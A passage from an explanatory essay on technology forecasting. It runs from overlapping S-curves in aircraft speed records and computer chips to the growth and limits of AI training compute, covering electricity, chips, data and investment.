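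The choice of measure explains part of the gap. Jakhmola and colleagues forecast a share of electricity, which cannot exceed 100%, while Wagenvoort forecasts an amount of energy, which has no such limit. The forecasts also draw on different cases. National records of wind and solar power include the effects of crowded grids, local opposition and policy reversals. Wagenvoort's histories cover many more kinds of technology, but he required complete S-curves, which largely excludes inventions that never took off. But he had also found that standard fits underestimate the ceiling even when the data cover 30% of the curve, so a method that corrects for this should give higher forecasts.

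His method does not produce high forecasts for everything. Its median for wind power in 2050 is about 5 PWh, below many climate scenarios. But the top of its range for solar power is 36 times the bottom, so the range is of limited use to anyone planning a power grid.

Solar output rose by about 0.6 PWh in 2025. If it rose by that amount every year, it would reach about 18 PWh in 2050, somewhat above the *Nature Energy* median and near the bottom of Wagenvoort's range. Reaching 80 PWh by then would take average growth of 14% a year. That is about half the 2025 rate, but yearly additions would have to start rising again and keep rising long after solar power had become the world's main source of electricity.

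## Aircraft speed and computer chips: when one technology succeeds another

World solar additions could keep accelerating while individual countries slowed, because solar was only starting to grow in others. A trend can also continue because a new technology takes over from one that has reached its limit. Aircraft speed and computer chips both advanced this way for decades. The aircraft speed record stopped rising in 1976. Chip clock speeds stalled around 2005, but the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept increasing.

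### Seventy years of speed records

The table gives a selection of official speed records for crewed aircraft.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Piston | 41 |
| 1913 | Deperdussin Monocoque | Piston | 204 |
| 1923 | Curtiss R2C-1 | Piston | 429 |
| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston | 709 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
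| 1953 | North American F-100 | Jet | 1,215 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | 1,822 |
| 1962 | Mikoyan-Gurevich Ye-166 | Jet | 2,681 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 3,530 |

By the late 1930s, propeller aircraft with piston engines were close to their limit of speed. Air resistance grows with the square of speed, so the power needed grows roughly with the cube, and doubling the speed takes about eight times the power. The tips of a propeller also move through the air faster than the aircraft does, so they approach the speed of sound first, and the propeller then loses much of its efficiency. The official record for a piston aircraft in level flight was 855 km/h in 2017, only 13% above the 1939 figure.

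Jet engines, which have no propeller, raised the record by 29% as soon as official flights resumed after the Second World War. Thinner and swept-back wings reduced the extra drag near the speed of sound, and afterburners added thrust by burning more fuel in the exhaust. The record more than tripled between 1945 and 1965, then rose by only 6% over the next eleven years.

The last increase came on 28 July 1976, when Eldon Joersz and George Morgan flew an SR-71 at 3,529.56 km/h, or 3.3 times the speed of sound. The record was still unbeaten four decades later, according to *40 Years Ago Today* (2016), a press release from FAI, the international body that certifies aviation records. No one has beaten it since, although FAI's official entry, *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)*, now marks it as retired because of changes to the rules.

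Astral Codex Ten describes this history as three or four generations of technology, ending with ramjets. A ramjet has no compressor and uses the aircraft's speed to compress the incoming air. FAI lists the SR-71's engine as a turbojet, which has a compressor. But at high speed, some of the air bypassed most of the compressor and went straight to the afterburner, so the engine worked partly like a ramjet.

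### Why no faster aircraft followed

Heat was the main physical obstacle. Air that comes to rest against a fast aircraft is compressed and warms up to a temperature of about

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High in the atmosphere T is about 217 K, or −56 °C. The formula gives about 120 °C at Mach 2, more than 400 °C at Mach 3.3 and more than 1,000 °C at Mach 5. The supersonic airliner Concorde flew at just over Mach 2, and its aluminium alloy could withstand about 127 °C, according to Alphr's *The science of supersonic*. Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly of titanium to get past Mach 3.

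Higher speeds were still possible despite the heat. The American X-15 reached 7,274 km/h with a pilot on board in 1967, nine years before the SR-71's record, but it was a rocket plane released in flight from a bomber, so it was not in the same class. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A flew at nearly 11,000 km/h with an engine that took its oxygen from the air, but only for about ten seconds. Turning such experiments into aircraft that could take off from a runway and fly for hours would have required funding.

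Armed forces had paid for almost all of the post-war speed records, but they had less and less reason to continue. Anti-aircraft missiles could fly faster than any crewed aircraft, and satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot. The US Air Force retired the SR-71 in the 1990s without a faster replacement.

Airlines were the other possible buyers. In the 1960s it seemed obvious that supersonic airliners would replace slower jets, as jets had replaced propellers. SBS's *What ever happened to the promise of supersonic flight?* puts the original estimate for Concorde's development at £70 million. By the time production started, British and French taxpayers had spent about £1.5 billion. Concorde burned 94 tonnes of fuel crossing the Atlantic, enough for a Boeing 787 to cross three times. The 787 also carries more than twice as many passengers, so Concorde burned at least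 six times as much fuel per seat. Airlines had placed non-binding orders, but SBS reports that they never took them up. Only 14 Concordes flew commercially, all for British Airways and Air France.

Noise reduced the market further. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that merge into a loud boom on the ground. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over the country. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers at the time could not identify an acceptable level of boom, so the agency prohibited the speed instead of limiting the noise. The ban never applied to military aircraft, so it cannot explain why the speed record stopped rising, but it closed many of the routes where an airline might have earned back the cost of a faster plane.

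In the 1990s NASA tried again with a programme to develop a successor to Concorde. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Boeing then studied the idea and found that such a plane would have to be as quiet and economical as the best slower airliners, which was impossible. NASA lost its industrial partner and ended the programme in 1998. Airliners today fly at about the same speed as the Boeing 707 of the 1950s.

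The noise limit may now be lifting. In 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the pressure of the boom at ground level. Concorde's boom was close to 2 pounds per square foot. *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone* (Cameron, 2026) reports that NASA's quiet X-59 reached its target speed and altitude for the first time in June. That speed is about Mach 1.4, less than half the SR-71's. A new rule could make supersonic passenger flights legal again, but it would not bring anyone closer to the 1976 record or lower the cost of fuel.

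### Why clock speed stalled

A processor carries out its operations in step with a clock, and for decades faster clocks made unchanged programs run faster. Intel's first Pentium chips ran at up to 66 megahertz (million cycles a second) in 1993. In late 2004 the company's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, a 58-fold increase in about eleven years. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 gigahertz for short periods, only 63% more.

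The earlier growth depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly proportional to

P = CV²f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers make every dimension of a transistor 1.4 times smaller, so that twice as many fit on the same area. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4. If engineers also lower the voltage by 1.4 and raise the clock speed by 1.4, each transistor uses half as much power. The chip then has twice as many transistors, all of them faster, and gives off no more heat than before.

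The operating voltage could not keep falling. To run at a lower voltage, a transistor must also switch on at a lower voltage, and the current it leaks when off grows exponentially as that switching voltage falls. By the early 2000s, leakage used a large share of a chip's power, and engineers had to hold the operating voltage near one volt. The table shows what one further round of shrinking does.

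| Change per generation | Voltage falls, clock rises | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Heat per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

If the voltage stays fixed, rising clock speeds double a chip's heat per area in every generation. Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned in 2001 that if the trend continued, chips would give off as much heat per area as a nuclear reactor by 2005 and as the surface of the sun by 2015. Engineers could foresee this limit from the physics several years before clock speeds stopped rising, but there was little sign of it in the clock speeds themselves, which nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2004.

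### More processors instead of faster ones

As transistors kept getting smaller, more of them fit on a chip, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A slower core can run at a lower voltage. If voltage and clock speed fall together, power falls with the cube of the speed, so a core at 80% speed uses 0.8³, or 51%, of the power. Two such cores use about as much power as one at full speed and can do 60% more work.

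They do so only if the work can be divided. If a share p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, the program speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

This is Amdahl's law. With p at 90%, 16 cores make a program 6.4 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. The speedup from adding cores therefore has its own limit, which is low for some programs and very high for others.

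Computer graphics can use thousands of processors at once, because a program can calculate each point of an image separately. Graphics processing units (GPUs) therefore contain many simple arithmetic units that work at the same time. From 2007, Nvidia's programming tools made it much easier to use GPUs for other work, such as scientific simulation and later training AI models.

| | GeForce 8800 GTX (November 2006) | GeForce RTX 5090 (January 2025) | Increase |
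|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units | 128 | 21,760 | 170-fold |
| Clock speed | 1.35 GHz | 2.41 GHz | 1.8-fold |
| Peak operations per second | 0.35 trillion | 105 trillion | 300-fold |
| Launch price | $599 | $1,999 | 3.3-fold |
| Operations per second per dollar | 0.58 billion | 52 billion | 91-fold |

Almost all of the increase came from more arithmetic units rather than faster clocks. Computing per dollar doubled about every 2.8 years, before adjusting for inflation. These are peak figures for 32-bit arithmetic, and a program that cannot keep all the units busy gains much less. Heat remains a constraint, since the newer card uses almost four times as much power.

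Chips differed from aircraft in the market for the next technology. People bought GPUs to play video games before anyone used them for AI, and sales of each generation helped fund the next. A better chip also gave most customers more computing for the same price, while a faster aircraft made every journey more expensive.

Whether a technology appears to have stopped improving also depends on the measure. Clock speed flattened much as aircraft speed did, and a chart of clock speed alone would suggest that chips had stopped improving. Both technologies kept progressing by other measures. In aviation, tickets became cheaper and passenger numbers rose to several times their 1976 level.

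### The mathematics of overlapping S-curves

A simple model shows how technologies with limits can produce a trend without one. Each technology follows a logistic curve with initial growth rate r. The ceiling of each is F times that of the one before, and its inflection point comes T years later. If the first has a ceiling of 1 and its inflection point in year 0, the total is

P(t) = Σ Fⁱ / (1 + exp(−r(t − iT)))

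where i numbers the technologies from 0. Each curve is a copy of the previous one, moved T years later and multiplied by F. Once several technologies have come and gone, the total therefore satisfies

P(t + T) = F × P(t)

On a log scale, this is a straight line with a ripple that repeats every T years. The average growth rate is (ln F)/T, which does not depend on r. Each technology must grow faster than this average at first to catch up with the total.

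Suppose each technology multiplies the ceiling by ten, a new one arrives every ten years, and r is 0.6 a year. The total then grows by an average of 26% a year and stays within about 15% of a straight line on a log scale. The table compares this with a case where the fourth and all later technologies arrive ten years late.

| Year | All on time | Fourth and later ones delayed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 6 |
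| 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 64 | 61 |
| 25 | 155 | 106 |
| 30 | 636 | 113 |
| 35 | 1,550 | 160 |
| 40 | 6,360 | 636 |
| 50 | 63,600 | 6,360 |

With the delay, the total grows by less than 7% between years 25 and 30, when it would otherwise have quadrupled. Growth returns to its old rate once the fourth technology takes over, but the total stays ten years behind, at a tenth of what it would have been. If only the fourth technology is late and the fifth arrives on schedule, the plateau is just as visible at first, but by year 40 the total is only 8% below its original path. The lasting loss depends on whether the delay also holds back later technologies.

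In year 30 of the delayed case, a forecaster who looked only at the total would see an almost complete S-curve with a ceiling of about 111. The next technology contributes 2.5 of the 113 units, but it is growing by about 80% a year, so someone who measured it separately could predict the recovery.

The model assumes, without explaining why, that new technologies arrive at regular intervals and that each brings an improvement by the same factor. These assumptions produce the straight line. If each new technology brought a smaller improvement than the last, or took longer to develop, growth would slow. If no further technology arrived, the total would approach a final ceiling, and until then the data would look the same as if the next technology were only late.

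Modis found that a new process should be 3% complete when the old one is about 90% complete. He was looking for the timing that makes the growth rates of successive S-curves add up to a smooth, regular wave. The example above is close to this, with the old technology at 93% of its ceiling when the new one is at 3% of its own. Because the new ceiling is ten times higher, the new technology already performs 30% as well as the old one at its best.

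Modis presents this as advice on when to introduce a replacement, and it does not show that replacements usually arrive on time. To apply it, a company has to know the ceilings of both technologies. The old technology's ceiling is difficult to estimate because early fits can be far off, and the new technology's is even harder to estimate when it is only 3% complete.

### Kurzweil, Foster and Christensen

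The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that new technologies do keep arriving. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he plotted the computing power that $1,000 could buy over the twentieth century. The machines used electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each of these five "paradigms" had limits, but in his account, nearing a limit encourages people to develop the next paradigm. He also argued that progress speeds up further progress, so growth is faster than exponential. By his figures, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

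Kurzweil was right that computing per dollar would keep growing after clock speeds stalled, but it grew much more slowly than he expected. If it had doubled every year, the two graphics cards above would differ by a factor of about 300,000 instead of 91. Counting the low-precision arithmetic that many AI programs can use raises the factor to about 2,900, which is still a hundred times too small. His mechanism also applies only where people are willing to pay for a successor. Aircraft designers knew in the 1970s that they were near a limit, but no new paradigm in speed followed.

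Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, was more interested in why companies miss these changes. In *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986), he plotted performance against the money and effort spent on a technology. Early work yields little, later work yields a great deal, and the returns shrink as the technology nears its physical limits. A newcomer with a younger technology then gets more improvement for each dollar than an established firm improving the old one. Foster's examples include tyre cord, where DuPont stayed with nylon while its rival Celanese moved to polyester.

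A flat line over time may show either that a technology has reached its limit or that people have stopped trying to improve it. Plotted against time, aircraft speed has been flat for half a century. Foster's chart puts effort on the horizontal axis instead, and there the line would hardly have moved to the right since 1976, because so little money went into beating the record.

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School found evidence for the second possibility in two 1992 papers on disk drives. In the first, he reported that manufacturers reached different limits with the same components, and that some got far more out of an old technology than others. He suggested that forecasting a technology's maturity may cause a slowdown, because a firm that expects a plateau moves its engineers elsewhere.

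His second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), found that newcomers had an advantage over established firms with new architectures, which combine components in a different way, but not with new components. A new architecture often starts in a separate market where customers value different qualities, so it doesn't have to compete for the same buyers while it is still weaker. GPUs later followed a similar path. They were poor at running ordinary programs, but they improved for years in the games market before scientists and AI researchers adopted them.

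### Irregular steps

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve on a wider range of products, using 14 technologies from four markets. The results contradicted the theory that a technology improves along a single S-curve. Performance usually stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. The performance curves of competing technologies sometimes crossed more than once, and sometimes never. They describe, for example, how gas-discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, then regained the lead after almost 20 years through a large improvement.

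In a larger study, *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tested whether these steps could help forecasters. They covered 25 technologies, including lamps, batteries, screens and data storage. Their model, Step And Wait, predicts how long a technology will stay at its current level and how large the next jump will be. They hid the last five years of each record and compared the model's predictions with those of several others. The table shows the median error on a logarithmic scale, where 0.20 means the forecast was off by about 22%.

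| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 |
| No change at all | 0.24 |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 |
| Bass curve | 0.28 |
| Gompertz curve | 0.31 |
| Exponential curve | 0.45 |

Assuming no improvement for five years worked better than any of the smooth curves. Many of the technologies had long pauses, averaging 14 years for gas-discharge lamps and almost 20 for incandescent bulbs. Adding information such as a technology's age and number of competitors improved Step And Wait to 0.13 but did not improve the logistic curve.

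These researchers recorded the best product on sale each year. This method favours steps, because such a record can only stay flat or jump, even if engineers make steady progress in the laboratory. The size and timing of the steps also vary a great deal. Magnetic storage improved every 15 months on average, so its steps would look like a fairly smooth curve over several decades. The finding is therefore a stronger reason to distrust smooth curves for the next five years than for the next fifty.

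Sood and colleagues also found that newer technologies improved faster than older ones, as Kurzweil's theory predicts. But many newer ones transmit or store data, while the oldest are lamps and batteries, which have much less room to improve. Almost all of the technologies improved more slowly than the 18-month doubling often called Moore's law. Magnetic storage, for example, took 28 months to double.

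### Can any history be drawn as a series of S-curves?

A critic can object that the theory explains any outcome after the fact. If growth continues, a new S-curve must have started, and if growth stops, the next one has not arrived. The mathematics supports this objection, because enough logistic curves added together will fit almost any rising series. Each curve has three adjustable constants, so four curves have twelve, more than the eleven speed records in the table above.

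Even supporters of S-curves recognise the problem. When Modis suggested to the forecaster Cesare Marchetti that anything that grows will fit a logistic, Marchetti agreed that this was true of anything that begins and ends. Modis regards this as a provocation, but he also writes that a large S-curve can be broken into a series of smaller ones, so the growth data alone do not determine how many curves there are.

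Moore's law has been similarly flexible. Moore first described a doubling every year in the number of components on a chip, and later a doubling every two years. Sood and colleagues point out that doubling every year gives a 1,000-fold improvement in ten years, while doubling every 18 months gives a 100-fold improvement. Moore said the law had come to refer to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that looks like a straight line on a log scale, so it can't be proved wrong unless someone states the slope in advance.

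The objection is weaker when evidence other than the total separates the curves. Propeller and jet aircraft have different engines, and the piston record continued on its own after 1939 and stayed almost flat, so no one has to infer the change of technology from the overall record. Dividing the jet era into several curves is harder to justify, because turbojets set all of its official records. The same problem arises with Kurzweil's paradigms. Relays and vacuum tubes are clearly different devices, but an integrated circuit is made of transistors, and a GPU is an integrated circuit. Whether the move to parallel chips counts as a new paradigm depends on the definition, as did the decision by Hubbert's defenders to give shale oil its own curve.

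A forecast based on overlapping curves can be tested if it specifies the next technology and roughly when it will take over. Astral Codex Ten suggests that such a forecast was possible for aircraft, since a good engineer could have calculated the limit of the last engines and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next ones. The engineer's task was easier because the limits of materials were known, whereas governments and airlines spent more than a decade planning for a supersonic passenger market that failed to appear.

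By the time each trend stalled, however, its prospects were easier to judge. In 2005, people could already buy possible successors to faster clocks, such as dual-core computers and graphics cards with dozens of arithmetic units. In 1976, research aircraft had flown faster than the SR-71, but there was no customer for a production model to succeed it.

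## AI computing power: what feeds its growth and what limits it

AI companies train their models on descendants of the graphics chips that kept computing per dollar rising after clock speeds stalled. The chips are still improving, but AI's computing power, or compute, has grown much faster because companies also buy far more of them. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. The number of operations in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of the difference comes from spending on training, which has risen 3.5-fold a year.

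### The loop

A better model brings an AI company more customers and investors. Their money pays for more chips, which the company uses to serve customers and train an even better model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an extreme case. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

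Cheaper compute can strengthen the feedback loop, as cheaper panels did for solar power. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reports that the unit cost of computing is falling sharply, but usage is rising even faster, so total spending keeps climbing.

The loop also has a long delay. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, so companies order capacity before they know what their future models will earn. If demand then falls short, the sites already under construction will still open, and the industry will have overshot. In 2026, however, Axios found that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year.

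### A training run, a company and the world

Published growth rates for AI compute differ widely because they measure different things. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's dashboard, its article on frontier labs, and its record of the largest data centres. The figures for chips measure computing power, not the number of chips.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
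| OpenAI's total compute, 2023–2025 | about 4-fold | 6 months |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| All AI chips in the world, 2025 | about 3-fold | 8 months |
| New AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

Growth in sales of new chips has already slowed since 2023, when sales rose sixfold. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

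A company's AI compute can grow faster than the world's total only if the company's share of that total rises. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Suppose they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their combined share then doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow hardly any faster than the total. This limit would not be visible beforehand in a chart of either company's compute.

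A single training run uses only part of a company's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the electricity used for AI is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as a standard measure of compute, and Anthropic probably had more than a million. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a third of that speed, a million of them would perform 10²⁶ operations in about three and a half days.

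### How much compute Claude models use

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

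The figure is far below the trend. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At fivefold growth a year, a leading model released three years later would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁷, at least 25 times as many as most of the 2026 Claude models. The Claude total appears to include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, cites a clarification from McCandlish on this point.

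The word "most" allows for some larger models. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who had estimated about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for some of the Opus models, lowered that estimate but argued that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶. The trend is also based on older evidence, because companies usually keep these figures secret and Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. The largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, which it estimates used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

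Anthropic's spending on compute nevertheless kept quadrupling every year. A company's total spending is therefore a better guide to the speed of the feedback loop than the size of one training run. McCandlish also concluded that a law covering only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations can miss capable ones. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

### The 2024 study of limits

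In its 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow in 2030.

| Limit | Supply available to one run | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity, sites across the US | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
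| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the run | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

A run needs all of these at once, so the tightest limit determines how large it can be. The study concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training took, and that electricity would run short first, followed by chips.

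Easing the tightest limit allows growth only until it reaches the next one. Suppose electricity allows 2 × 10²⁹ operations and chips allow 9 × 10²⁹, the study's central estimate. Unlimited electricity would then make the largest run only 4.5 times bigger, which is 13 months of growth at a fourfold increase per year.

The training run that the study projected would be possible by 2030 is 400 times larger than Grok 4's. Fourfold yearly growth would close that gap in a little over four years, in late 2029, so the public record up to 2025 was on schedule. The 2026 Claude models raise a question the study left open, whether companies will want runs that large if smaller ones are good enough.

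### Electricity

The researchers calculated the power needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by starting from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips requiring 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would require about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW.

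Construction has gone quickly since then. In August 2024, the largest data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100s. In November 2026, the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the power of 1.5 million H100s. OpenAI's total electrical capacity tripled each year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW two years later. The study had projected growth of about 47% a year for all AI data centres in the United States.

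Larger data centers usually take longer to build, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that this would slow the growth of computing power. One example was Meta's Hyperion site, which Epoch AI then expected in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, so the expected delay for this site is shorter than the one used in the argument.

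Connecting a data centre to the grid may be harder than building it. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that AI sites account for about three quarters of the increase. The agency says growth is limited by delays in grid connections and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support.

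Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the projection implies growth of only 16% a year. For AI sites, the increase is about 44 GW of average use. Current spending could add more than that. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, so $1 trillion a year, roughly the present rate, would pay for about 100 GW over four years. Even if the sites drew only 60% of their capacity on average, they would use about 60 GW. Some of the money will replace old chips in existing sites, which narrows the gap. The rest of the gap means that either the projection is too low, as the agency's solar scenarios were, or many sites will wait for power.

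### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs very fast memory beside its processor, and joining the two requires advanced packaging. The 2024 study identified packaging and memory as the parts of chip production that held back expansion. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026.

The study's central estimate was that one company could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a single run by 2030. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 780 million by the end of 2029, and such a run would need about 13% of the world's AI chips. That is still plausible for one of the largest companies, but only if memory and packaging plants keep expanding at the present pace for three more years.

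Demand for chips comes from running models as well as training them. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Better software helped the capacity to run AI agents grow 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold.

### Data and delays inside a run

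Training takes about six operations per token for each of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it was trained on about 16 trillion tokens. Developers usually enlarge the model and its data in proportion, so the data grows only with the square root of compute. A run 5,000 times larger would need about 70 times as much data, or 1.2 quadrillion tokens.

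This is near the lower end of the study's range. The public web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, and the researchers reached their higher figures by also counting images, audio and video and by assuming models would train on the same data several times. They thought AI-written text could add much more. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, is less optimistic and predicts that natural text will run out between 2027 and 2029, about when growth in training compute slows.

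Delays would limit the size of a training run even if a company had unlimited chips and data. A model processes a batch of text layer by layer and then adjusts its parameters, and it must finish each update before starting the next. Nine months contain about 24 million seconds, so a run of that length could make at most 2.4 million updates if each took ten seconds. Engineers can put more text into each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra text improves the model less and less. The study found that this limit would take effect only above 3 × 10³⁰ operations, 15 times the size of the run it projected by 2030.

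Growth from longer training runs will end sooner. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Once a run would take more than about nine months, developers do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around 2027. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

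### Money

Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Suppose AI spending is $1 trillion a year at the end of 2026, and world output is $120 trillion and grows by 5% a year in current dollars. The time until spending reaches a share L of world output is

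t = ln(L / 0.83%) / ln(1.70 / 1.05)

in years, where 0.83% is the share at the start. The table gives the resulting dates, along with those for slower and faster growth in spending.

| Share of world output | Spending grows 35% a year | 70% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | September 2027 | May 2027 | April 2027 |
| 3% | early 2032 | August 2029 | end of 2028 |
| 10% | late 2036 | early 2032 | late 2030 |

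If spending grows 70% a year, raising the limit from 3% to 10% of world output delays reaching it by two and a half years. Spending would equal all of world output by late 2036, so growth at this rate must end within ten years, regardless of what investors think of AI. The last column is closest to what OpenAI and Anthropic would need if they could no longer increase their share of AI computing power. Total investment would then have to more than double every year for them to quadruple their compute annually, even with better chips.

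AI could raise the limit by making the economy grow faster, but if world output grew by 20% a year instead of 5%, spending that rose by 70% a year would reach 10% of it only two years later, in early 2034. Electricity would almost certainly stop this growth before money did, because at today's cost per gigawatt, 10% of world output in 2032 would pay for about 400 GW of data centres in a single year, equal to a third of US generating capacity in 2024.

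Financing was not the tightest limit in 2026. In an August study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. However, the large cloud companies were on course to invest more than their operations brought in from the third quarter onwards. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or find outside investors, which makes the feedback loop more sensitive to changes in investor sentiment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes a continuation of the trends until 2030 as feasible, and lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not continue, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

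### What slower growth would do to capabilities

AI compute would keep growing for years after investment stopped rising. The world's stock of AI chips tripled to about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so roughly 13 million were new. If companies kept adding that many each year, the stock would grow by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to the abilities of AI. They used the time horizon, a measure from the evaluator METR of how long a task takes a human if a model can complete it with a given probability. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and on a multiplier A for the efficiency of algorithms:

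Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The second equation means that more experiments bring faster progress, but each further gain is harder to find. Dividing it by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate is steady only if it is λ/β times the growth rate of E. A slowdown in compute therefore slows AI progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

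Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If the model is right, F must then be a power law, and the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would too.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share the same algorithms but differ in size. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The points flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not regard the test as decisive.

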